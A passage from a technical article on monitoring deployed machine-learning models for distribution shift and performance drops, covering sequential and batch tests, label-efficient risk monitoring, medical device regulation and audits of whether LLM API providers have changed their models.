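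Conformal martingales have weaknesses too. Because new observations join the comparison set, data that follow a lasting change gradually stop looking unusual and the capital stops growing, as happened in some of the wine experiments. A monitor that misses a change early on may therefore never detect it. The order in which data arrive can also cause problems. If one site uploads its pictures in the morning and another in the afternoon, the stream isn't exchangeable even when the month's mixture hasn't changed. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new observations in batches of reasonable size before testing them, which means waiting for each batch to fill.

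A drastic change can also leave the p-values uniform. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs such a change even with the best possible score given full knowledge of the original distribution. No martingale that bets on those p-values can detect the change, however long it runs.

### Window length, delay and power

Many monitors use fixed windows instead, and the operator has to choose their length. A longer window gives the test more statistical power, but the monitor can't raise an alarm until the window is full.

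Suppose the clinic tests the average score of one window after another, and sets the significance level to give one false alarm a year on average, or one per 24,000 photographs. For a window of 100, that level is 100/24,000, or 0.4 percent. The average delay is the window length divided by the test's power. For example, a test with 50 percent power needs two windows on average. The table gives the average delay in photographs for three sizes of change, assuming the change begins at the start of a window. Here d is the rise in the average score, in standard deviations.

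| Window length | Delay, d = 0.1 | Delay, d = 0.25 | Delay, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,200 | 370 | 50 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 220 | 100 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 230 | 200 |
| 500 | 860 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

No window length is best for every change. A window of 50 detects the largest change within a day but takes about seven weeks to detect the smallest. A window of 500 detects the smallest in about two weeks but takes more than a week to detect the largest. An operator can run several lengths side by side and divide the permitted false alarms among them. The CUSUM procedure in effect tries every window that ends at the latest input, because it uses the starting point from which its running sum has grown most.

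### A detectable shift may be harmless

Long windows and sensitive tests can also detect shifts too small to matter. A service with a million inputs a day can detect a rise of 0.003 standard deviations in an average score within one day, with 90 percent power. Almost any real stream changes by that much, so the alarm would be correct but wouldn't justify retraining the model. Larger shifts can be harmless too, like those in COIL-100 and MNIST.

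The harm from a shift depends on the model and the task as well as on the shift's size. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate this with two classes of points that follow normal distributions. In one example, the class centers are four standard deviations apart, and the share of the first class falls from 70 to 30 percent. The error rate of the best classifier for the original mixture rises from 2.1 to 3.0 percent. In another example, the centers are two standard deviations apart, and the share of the first class grows from 25 to 75 percent. The error rate then doubles from 13 to 26 percent. A batch test would easily detect either shift, but the operator could not tell from its p-value which one mattered.

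The right response to a shift also depends on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a fault in the data pipeline fills in zeros for active listeners, who are no more likely to leave than before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second for repairing the pipeline.

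This also limits attempts to estimate accuracy without labels (the correct answers to recent inputs). One common method gives more weight to the labeled reference inputs that resemble the recent ones. In the music example, its estimate of the F1 score, a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1, was off by an average of 0.01 when listeners' behavior had changed. When the pipeline had failed, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that performance hadn't changed. A second method, which assumes that the correct answers are the same as before, was off by 0.05 for the pipeline failure and 0.41 for the change in behavior.

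### Harm that leaves the inputs unchanged

A monitor that uses only inputs can't detect a pure concept shift, however much harm the shift does. Suppose a new guideline changes the correct grade for one in ten of the clinic's photographs, all of which the model used to grade correctly. The model's accuracy falls by ten percentage points. But the distribution of photographs hasn't changed, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent has a power of only 5 percent.

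The same is true of per-input scores, martingales on inputs and tests on the model's own outputs, all of which depend only on the inputs. A larger batch doesn't help, but labels for some recent cases can.

### Testing for a rise in the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed the sequential test for harm that several later methods build on. It works with risk, which is the model's average loss. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0, the risk is the error rate. The hypotheses are

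H₀: risk in deployment ≤ risk on reference data + ε  
H₁: risk in deployment > risk on reference data + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. A shift that leaves the risk unchanged, or lowers it, satisfies the null hypothesis however large the shift is.

The operator uses labeled reference data to calculate an upper bound on the original risk. As labels for recent inputs arrive, the operator updates a lower bound on the risk in deployment, using a method that keeps the bound valid at every step at once. The test raises an alarm when

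lower bound on deployment risk > upper bound on reference risk + ε

The probability that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses and divides between the two bounds. The losses must be bounded and the inputs independent, but the deployment distribution may keep changing. Labels can arrive late and can cover only some of the inputs, though the labeled inputs should be representative of the rest.

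If the clinic's model has an error rate of 11 percent on 1,000 labeled photographs, the upper bound might be about 13.5 percent. (Podkopaev and Ramdas found a margin of 2.5 points in a simulation with 1,000 reference examples.) With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold is 18.5 percent, so the true error rate has to rise by more than 7.5 points before the clinic can count on an alarm.

When the distribution keeps changing, the test applies to the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. Suppose the clinic labels the same number of pictures every month, and the error rate is 11 percent for a year and then jumps to 26 percent. The average takes another year to reach 18.5 percent. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. As with CUSUM, the guarantee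 then concerns the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ observations. A δ of 5 percent guarantees an average of only 20 observations before a false alarm, so this version needs a far smaller δ.

Experiments with altered digits tested whether the error rate of a small network had risen by more than 10 points. The test raised no alarm on the original digits, and only moving the digits to a different position consistently triggered one. To a person, that is arguably the mildest of the changes tested. Another experiment, on CIFAR-10 images with added fog, monitored a model that outputs a set of possible labels and checked how often the set contained the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

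*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another sequential method to the same problem and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when average loss rises more.

### D3M, a test that needs no deployment labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which tries to detect harmful shifts from inputs alone. When models that fit the training data about equally well disagree on new inputs, D3M, like Detectron, treats this as a sign that the deployed model's predictions may be unreliable.

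D3M indirectly tests the null hypothesis that the deployed model makes no more errors on the new inputs than on the old ones.

1. The developers train the network with a special last layer that produces a distribution over logits instead of a single set. The average prediction serves as the model's answer.
2. For a batch of held-out reference inputs, the software draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's answers. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
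3. In deployment, it calculates the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is among the highest 10 percent of the reference values, or whatever share the operator has chosen.

Unlike Detectron, D3M needs no new classifiers and no training data once the model is deployed, which helps hospitals that may not keep that data.

The theory assumes that the correct answer to any given input hasn't changed, so D3M can't detect the new guideline. The theory also doesn't show that an alarm means harm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a rise in disagreement of at least 2(κ + ε) implies a rise in errors, where ε is a small error rate and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event differs between the old and new distributions. But a disagreement between two fixed models is itself such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. The condition therefore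 can't hold when there is a shift, and experiments are needed to show whether alarms usually mean harm.

The table shows the share of harmful shifts detected at a significance level of 10 percent. The heart-disease data come from different hospitals, and the other two datasets are CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17.

| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
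| Heart disease | Detectron | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Heart disease | Black-box shift detection | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Black-box shift detection | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Camelyon17 | Black-box shift detection | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

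With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99 percent of the shifts in each of the three collections. Its results with small batches varied a lot between training runs. The 0.69 for heart disease, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.33.

The researchers also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. Over several years, the patients changed but the model's performance hardly did, and D3M raised few alarms while some other methods raised many. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance dropped clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the drop.

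These figures probably overstate how well D3M would work in practice. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts being tested, but a clinic has no examples of next year's shift to tune on. They also counted only the training runs in which the false-alarm rate on held-out data stayed below 10 percent, though a clinic could apply the same check before deployment and retrain if the model failed it.

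### Prediction-powered monitoring with a few labels

A test that uses labels can detect a concept shift, but it may need a lot of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give an approximate formula for the delay of the test that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed. With one label per step and a shift that is present from the start, the number of labels is

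ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v)

where Δ is the distance between the true error rate and the alarm line, v is the variance of a single loss, δ is the part of the false-alarm probability assigned to the deployment bound, and ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ. The operator chooses λ, between 0 and 1. With δ at 2.5 percent, an alarm line at 18.5 percent and the best λ, the clinic would need about 320 labels to detect an error rate of 26 percent. To detect 21 percent, it would need about 2,150, more than a month's photographs.

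Prediction-powered risk monitoring, or PPRM, reduces this number with the help of a second model that labels the remaining inputs. These synthetic labels may be wrong, so the method uses the few true labels to correct for their errors:

estimated risk = synthetic risk on unlabeled inputs + true risk on labeled inputs − synthetic risk on labeled inputs

Suppose the clinic's model disagrees with the second model on 20 percent of the unlabeled photographs. On the labeled ones, it disagrees with the second model 18 percent of the time and with the true grades 14 percent of the time. The estimated error rate is 20 + 14 − 18, or 16 percent. The two synthetic terms (20 and 18 percent) cancel on average because both sets of photographs come from the same distribution, so the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate less variable. PPRM also multiplies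 both synthetic terms by a factor set from past data, which reduces the second model's influence when it does little to reduce this variability.

The null hypothesis is that the average risk since monitoring began never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance. The test requires bounded losses and at least one true label at every step, but no assumption about the second model's accuracy. The alarm rule is the same as before, with the new estimate replacing the one from labels alone.

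Zhang and colleagues compared PPRM with the labels-only test and with a method that uses no labels in deployment. Each step had one labeled input and 15 unlabeled ones. In the first experiment, CIFAR-10 images gradually became noisier. In the second, a small language model had to answer harder questions from step 200 onward.

| | Images | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk passes the limit | step 600 | step 280 |
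| PPRM raises an alarm | about 760 | about 500 |
| Labels-only test raises an alarm | about 800 | about 530 |

The label-free method raised no alarm during the image experiment. PPRM shortened the delay by about a fifth for images and an eighth for the language model, which is useful but modest. The quality of the second model made a larger difference. In the language-model experiment, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five second models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

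The researchers allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm in most experiments, and a stricter limit would make these delays longer. Because the test uses the average since the start, a delay counted from when the null hypothesis becomes false also leaves out some of the time since the shift. The questions got harder at step 200, but the null hypothesis became false 80 steps later, and PPRM raised an alarm 300 steps after the change.

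### How slowly a small change in correctness shows up

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little a monitor can detect with a small label budget. The paper studies systems that act on a model's answer only when a score suggests the answer is reliable. In one experiment, models sorted requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted. The researchers created a concept shift by leaving the requests unchanged and turning a fraction of the confident, correct results into errors. The monitor labeled 5 percent of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, with a Bonferroni correction.

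When the fraction was 2.5 percent, the monitor detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time. This appears to be a percentage of experimental runs, not of faulty answers, because 17 alarms in 150 runs (five models with 30 repetitions each) would be 11.3 percent.

If the 2,000 probes are requests, the monitor had labels for only about 100 of them, and the shift would have added at most two or three errors among those. If one answer in twenty is normally wrong, the number of errors in 100 labels varies by about two by chance. So the low detection rate is due more to the small number of labels than to any particular weakness in the test.

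The input distribution hadn't changed, so reweighting the old data to match the new inputs couldn't help either. When 5 percent of the confident, correct results became errors, Priye and colleagues used fresh labels to restore the share of correct answers to 91 percent, but the system then answered only about half of the requests. At 10 percent, it couldn't meet its 90 percent target with enough certainty, so it answered none.

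## Choosing the wrong monitor in safety work

An operator can run a sound test and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, usually by mistaking a result about single inputs for a result about the population, or the reverse. Five errors of this kind matter most in safety work.

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In the validation data, 70 percent of the X-rays showed standing patients and 30 percent showed patients lying in bed, which are harder to read. The model was right on 92 percent of the standing X-rays and 80 percent of the bed X-rays, or 88.4 percent overall.

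### "The detector flagged nothing, so the population hasn't changed"

The group starts using the model in its intensive-care units, and bedside X-rays rise to 90 percent of the total. Accuracy falls to 81.2 percent. An OOD detector is unlikely to flag these X-rays, because almost a third of the reference data are also bedside X-rays.

A large batch with no flags is suspicious. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent should produce about 20 false flags in 2,000 ordinary X-rays, and the chance that it produces none is about two in a billion. Either the inputs have become more uniform than the reference data or the detector has stopped working.

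A batch test would catch this shift. If the hospitals record the type of each X-ray, staff can simply count them, since about 18 of the first 20 would be bedside X-rays instead of the expected six. They could also calculate the overall accuracy of 81.2 percent from the two group accuracies without waiting for new diagnoses, provided the model still does as well within each group as it did in validation.

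### "The batch passed, so every input in it is safe"

If a clerk files 20 knee X-rays under the code for chests in a week with 10,000 X-rays, a batch test will probably pass, because the chests dilute the effect of the knees. DataEval's manual includes a warning about this, and one of DataEval's batch tests could miss far more than 20 knees. The test checks whether an autoencoder has become worse, on average, at rebuilding the images. To avoid alarms over trivial shifts, the software treats any batch of more than 75 inputs as if it had 75. It then triggers an alarm only if the average error rises by about 0.19 standard deviations (1.645/√75). If the error for knees is 5 standard deviations higher than for chests, knees must make up about 3.8 percent of the batch to trigger the alarm, so the hospitals could put 300 knees a week through the chest model and the test would still pass.

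The cap makes sense for a monitor of populations. But a monitor that needs to stop a single knee X-ray has to check each image before a doctor sees the model's answer. Even with that check, the remaining answers aren't safe to rely on, because the model is wrong on more than a tenth of ordinary chest X-rays.

### "The batch failed, so this X-ray is suspect"

After the change in the intensive-care units, a batch test gives a p-value of 0.0001. The chance that a randomly chosen result is wrong has risen from about 12 to 19 percent. If the next patient is standing, the chance is still 8 percent, as it was before the alarm. A doctor might wrongly conclude from the p-value that the next patient's result is almost certainly unreliable.

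Staff should look for the cause by splitting the batch by ward, machine and date, correcting for the number of splits they try, and then act on the group that has changed. Suspending the whole service in the meantime may be reasonable, but it also takes the tool away from standing patients, for whom it works as well as ever.

### "The detector has an AUROC of 0.96, so it can monitor the population"

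An AUROC measures how well a score ranks particular out-of-distribution inputs above ordinary ones. It doesn't measure how the score responds to a change in the proportions of inputs. In the earlier experiment with handwritten 5s, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.96 when 5s were new to it and 0.44 when they were familiar. A low AUROC can also mislead, since a score that reaches only 0.64 on single inputs can detect a shift reliably once the operator averages the scores of a few dozen inputs.

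A buyer can find out more by measuring false alarms and power on simulated batches. The hospital group could draw 1,000 batches of 100 X-rays in the usual mixture and another 1,000 with 90 percent bedside X-rays. It should then try milder changes, such as 40 percent bedside X-rays, because extreme ones make any test look good. The group needs only X-rays that nobody used to fit the detector and a record of which were taken at the bedside, not diagnoses.

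### "The batch monitor will protect patients"

A batch alarm comes after the inputs that caused it, and by then people may have acted on the model's answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An alarm could have shortened that period but couldn't have repaired the answers users had already received.

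The damage before an alarm is roughly

extra errors = inputs before the alarm × rise in the error rate

Small changes can do more damage than large ones because they take so much longer to detect. With the label-based test in the previous section, the eye clinic needed about 320 labels to detect a rise in the error rate from 11 to 26 percent, and 2,150 to detect a rise to 21 percent. If staff labeled every photograph, the model would make about 48 extra errors before the test detected the larger rise, and 215 before it detected the smaller one.

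An operator should first decide how many extra errors are tolerable, then set the window length to match. Keeping a record of inputs and outputs lets staff recheck every case since the change began. If results can wait, as when screening letters go out once a week, the operator can hold the whole batch until the test is done. Holding the batch helps only if the test has enough power to detect the change.

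### Poor coverage without any shift

Both monitors can be right that nothing has changed while the model is unreliable for many of the people it serves. Rare kinds of input may together make up a large part of the population, even though the validation data contain few examples of each. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure of this. They divide inputs into kinds, called states, and choose a minimum number of examples τ. The blind-spot mass is

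B(τ) = total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the data

When τ is 1, this is the probability that the next input belongs to a state that the data don't contain at all. The Good–Turing method, from 1953, estimates it from f₁, the number of states that occur exactly once among n inputs:

B(1) ≈ f₁/n

Suppose that 2,000 rare eye conditions each affect one patient in 20,000, and together they affect 10 percent of patients. A validation set of 10,000 photographs would include about 607 of these conditions exactly once and miss about 1,213. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of patients with a missed condition is 607/10,000, or 6.1 percent. The true share is 1,213/20,000, also 6.1 percent. With τ at 5, almost all of the 10 percent counts as blind.

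Next month's patients come from the same distribution, so a batch test should find no shift. A per-input detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent can flag at most a tenth of the patients with rare conditions, even if it flags nobody else. Pal and colleagues likewise note that a shift test may correctly find no shift while rare states cause most of the failures.

The headline result needs more caution. It is a blind-spot mass of about 95 percent, with τ at 5, both for movement data from wrist sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. In the hospital data, a state was the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, so 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred fewer than five times. With so many possible codes and so few admissions, a high figure was almost inevitable. In another set of movement data, defining states by activity, sensor tilt and movement intensity, instead of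 activity alone, raised the number of states from 14 to 78. This also raised the blind-spot mass, although the data were the same. The calculations also use observed frequencies in place of true probabilities, so unseen states get a probability of zero and are left out of the total.

Thin coverage also doesn't imply poor accuracy, because a model may do well on a rare condition that resembles a common one. Blind-spot mass is most useful before deployment, when developers can use it to decide where to collect more data or test the model harder.

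### What medical regulators ask for

Regulators mainly ask whether a device still performs as well as its maker said it would, which is a question about a population. According to Koch and colleagues (2023), the European Union's Medical Device Regulation made stricter the requirements for manufacturers to monitor a device in use and show that it stays within its validated performance.

The US position is softer and still developing. In draft guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. MedTech Dive reported that the agency was considering comments on the draft before issuing a final version. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported in *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* that the agency had separately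 requested comments on six areas. One was what should trigger a response to monitoring data and what that response should be.

Updating the model is one response a manufacturer can prepare in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make certain planned changes without a new submission if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published nonbinding final guidance on these plans in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to identify foreseeable updates now and include testing and monitoring protocols for them in the plan. A company that does this can respond to a batch alarm much faster.

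In an August discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring after approval, among other topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, treats operations and monitoring as one step and real-world performance evaluation as another. In December, Yesil (2026) reported in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA was paying for a system to track devices in use. More than 1,600 authorized AI devices were available, and regulators had no central way to follow their performance.

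A manufacturer with only an out-of-distribution detector couldn't tell whether its device's performance had changed. With only a batch test on inputs, it could tell that the patient population had changed, but it would still need correct answers for some recent cases, or a good substitute for them, to tell whether the change had affected performance.

### The 2025 case for statistically valid monitoring

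Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals check their models manually and sporadically, often after harm has occurred, and should instead use formal tests with known error rates. Their scheme first tests for a shift in the data. If it finds one, it tests whether performance has dropped by more than a set margin or below a required minimum, and then looks for the patients affected.

They also propose a test for drops in accuracy that an average would hide. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent for women and rises from 80 to 90 percent for men, and each group makes up half of the patients. Overall accuracy stays at 85 percent. A two-sample test can detect the change if it is run on the inputs together with a record of whether each prediction was correct.

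It is sound to test for data shift and performance separately, but if the performance test runs only after the shift test finds a significant shift, the whole procedure can't be more statistically powerful than the shift test.

A more serious problem is that a model can pass a performance test even when its accuracy is below the required level. Suppose the required accuracy is 85 percent, the true accuracy is 78 percent and the hospital has correct answers for 50 recent cases. A test at the 5 percent level raises an alarm at 13 or more errors, which would happen only about 30 percent of the time. Dolin and colleagues suggest that one of their tests is useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but its null hypothesis is that performance has held up, and failing to reject that hypothesis is very weak evidence for it. To demonstrate compliance, the manufacturer would have to reject the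 hypothesis that accuracy is below 85 percent. With 50 cases, the model could make at most three errors, and a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would do that well only a quarter of the time.

They consider three alternatives. Continual learning updates the model as data arrive, but it needs a steady supply of correct answers and leaves regulators without a fixed version to examine. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred but not which patients it affected, and it relies on prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have. They object to conformal martingales because exchangeability is a fragile assumption in healthcare. That is true, but their own tests make a stronger assumption, that cases within each period are independent draws from one distribution.

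### Single requests and patterns of use

The same two questions arise for language models, which Dolin and colleagues do not discuss. A provider can run a classifier on every request, for example to detect a message from someone in crisis. It can also study usage in aggregate by sorting requests into topics and comparing each week's counts with a baseline.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day. One percent are questions about drug doses, which the model gets wrong 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for everything else. Then a popular health website adopts the service, and dose questions rise to 4 percent. Each one is familiar and permitted, so a request classifier flags none of them. The overall error rate rises only from 2.1 to 2.3 percent, but the number of wrong answers about doses rises from 1,000 to 4,000 a day. A count of topics would reveal the change immediately,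 and the provider could then test the model more thoroughly on dose questions.

The crisis message is the opposite case, because the service has to respond within seconds and a weekly chart can't help the person who wrote it. Charting the classifier's flags can still be useful. Suppose the classifier catches all 100 crisis messages on a normal day and also flags about 1,000 ordinary ones. If crisis messages treble, the daily total rises from 1,100 to 1,300, an increase of six standard deviations. The provider can then be confident that more people are in distress and add staff, even though most of the flags are still false.

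### Has the provider changed the model?

Companies that build on somebody else's language model have a further reason to run batch tests, because the provider may change the model without notice. The company controls the inputs, so it can send the same prompts each time. If the distribution of answers changes, either the model or the way the provider runs it has changed. One odd answer isn't enough to show this, since most services generate text partly at random.

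Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. They sent 25 prompts to each of two models, collected an average of ten answers per prompt and compared the answers with MMD. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test's median power was 77 percent against models that had a watermark or had been compressed to save money. The test could also use answers to prompts about Wikipedia articles to detect that a model had been trained further on code.

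In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one company's version of one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. By the researchers' measure, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Two endpoints can differ without one being worse. On a coding task, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Users who get an alarm should therefore rerun their own evaluations before switching providers.

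#### Cheaper tests for continuous use

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the cost, since a monitor has to repeat the test for as long as the service runs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a single letter, "x", and request a single token. They record the log probabilities returned for the most likely tokens and use a permutation test to compare the averages. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. On 290 slightly altered models, the AUROC, calculated over whole tests, was 0.92 for the single-token test and 0.67 for Gao and colleagues' test.

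They then followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. One of the suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the service turned tokens into text. Two of the companies they contacted said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The live monitor raised an alarm when its statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum. This rule is cautious but lacks the permutation test's known false-alarm rate. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model services, provide them.

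The method in Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. At a temperature T, a setting that controls randomness, a difference of δ between two logits makes one token exp(δ/T) times as likely as the other. If T is 0.001 and the tokens are tied, each appears half the time. Changing one logit by only 0.01 makes the odds about 22,000 to 1. If one token is already much more likely than the rest, the prompt gives the same token before and after the change, so it reveals nothing. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the output.

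Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compare how often it picks each option. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For four models they studied closely, more than 99.5 percent of decisions were correct. But that figure averages over 15 wrong models and one right one, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 percent.

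#### What an alarm about a provider can mean

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. For a DeepSeek model, moderate changes such as a request for lowercase answers triggered an alarm in at least 99 percent of audits. For a Claude model, minor changes triggered one in up to 31 percent. A user who sees such an alarm needs more evidence before accusing the reseller of supplying the wrong model.

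The tests also weaken when only some requests reach the altered model. If 16 percent do, as in the Anthropic case at its peak, a test based on an average needs about 39 times as many answers as it would if all of them did. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) shows that the performance of several tests depends on this share in the same way, using a mixture of a Gemma model and a compressed copy. Miao and colleagues can estimate the affected share if they have reference answers from the candidate models. In simulations of an even mixture, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The estimate doesn't show which answers came from which model.

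### A procedure for choosing

The choice of monitor is easier if the operator starts with the response to an alarm and leaves the statistics until later.

1. **Action.** Decide what somebody will do when the alarm goes off. If nobody can name an action, the monitor isn't worth running.
2. **Question.** Write down the fact that would justify the action. Rejecting an upload depends on that upload, while a warning to every hospital depends on the population.
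3. **Unit of error.** State the tolerable false-alarm rate in the unit that the action affects: per input, per batch or per year. If staff review flags, state the share of flags that may be false.
4. **Data.** Check how many reference inputs are available, whether correct answers arrive and how soon, and whether inputs come in related groups.
5. **Delay.** Work out how many inputs the model will process before the alarm and whether anyone can reverse the consequences.

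The table applies these steps to the main cases.

| Action | Question | Unit of error | Data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back one answer | Is this input foreign? | Per input, or share of false flags | Reference scores and the new input | Before anyone uses the answer |
| Investigate the service | Has the mixture of inputs changed? | Per batch or per year | Reference data and a recent batch | Hours to weeks |
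| Retrain or withdraw the model | Has performance fallen too far? | Per year | Correct answers for some recent inputs | Until enough answers arrive |
| Re-evaluate a provider's model | Do fixed prompts get different answers? | Per audit | Stored answers to the same prompts | One audit interval |
| Collect more validation data | Are many inputs of thinly covered kinds? | Error in the estimated share | Reference data and a list of kinds | Before deployment |

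A hospital may want to withdraw a model within a day of a drop in accuracy, but receive the diagnoses it needs to measure accuracy only after three months. It then has to pay for quicker labels, have doctors check the model's answers until the diagnoses arrive, or use a batch test on inputs as an early warning and accept that the shift it detects may be harmless.

### Running both monitors

Most safety-critical services need both monitors, because each detects failures that the other misses. If staff acted only when both monitors raised an alarm, there would be fewer false alarms, but the eye clinic would miss both the referral letter and the older camera.

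The staff time spent on false alarms depends mainly on the number of inputs. At three minutes each, the clinic's 20 or so false flags a month take an hour. If the batch test raises one false alarm a year and an investigation takes three working days, that adds an average of about two hours a month. If a service receives a million inputs a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, reviewing each flag for 30 seconds would take 83 hours a day, while the batch test would take almost no time in comparison. Such a service needs a much stricter threshold or an automatic response, such as asking the user to upload the picture again.

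The single-input detector can also interfere with the batch test. If it removes the highest-scoring 1 percent of inputs first, the batch lacks a tail that the reference data still have. The gap between the cumulative curves is then 0.01, and a KS test with 100,000 inputs in each sample would detect it almost every time. The operator should either test the batch before removing anything or apply the same filter to the reference data.

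A real shift can also make the detector raise more false alarms. Suppose a new camera raises the scores of ordinary photographs by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 3.4 percent, and the clinic gets about 68 false flags a month instead of 20. A batch alarm in the same month would suggest that the flags have a common cause. After tracing the cause to the camera and checking the model's accuracy on the new photographs, staff could use those photographs to set a new threshold.
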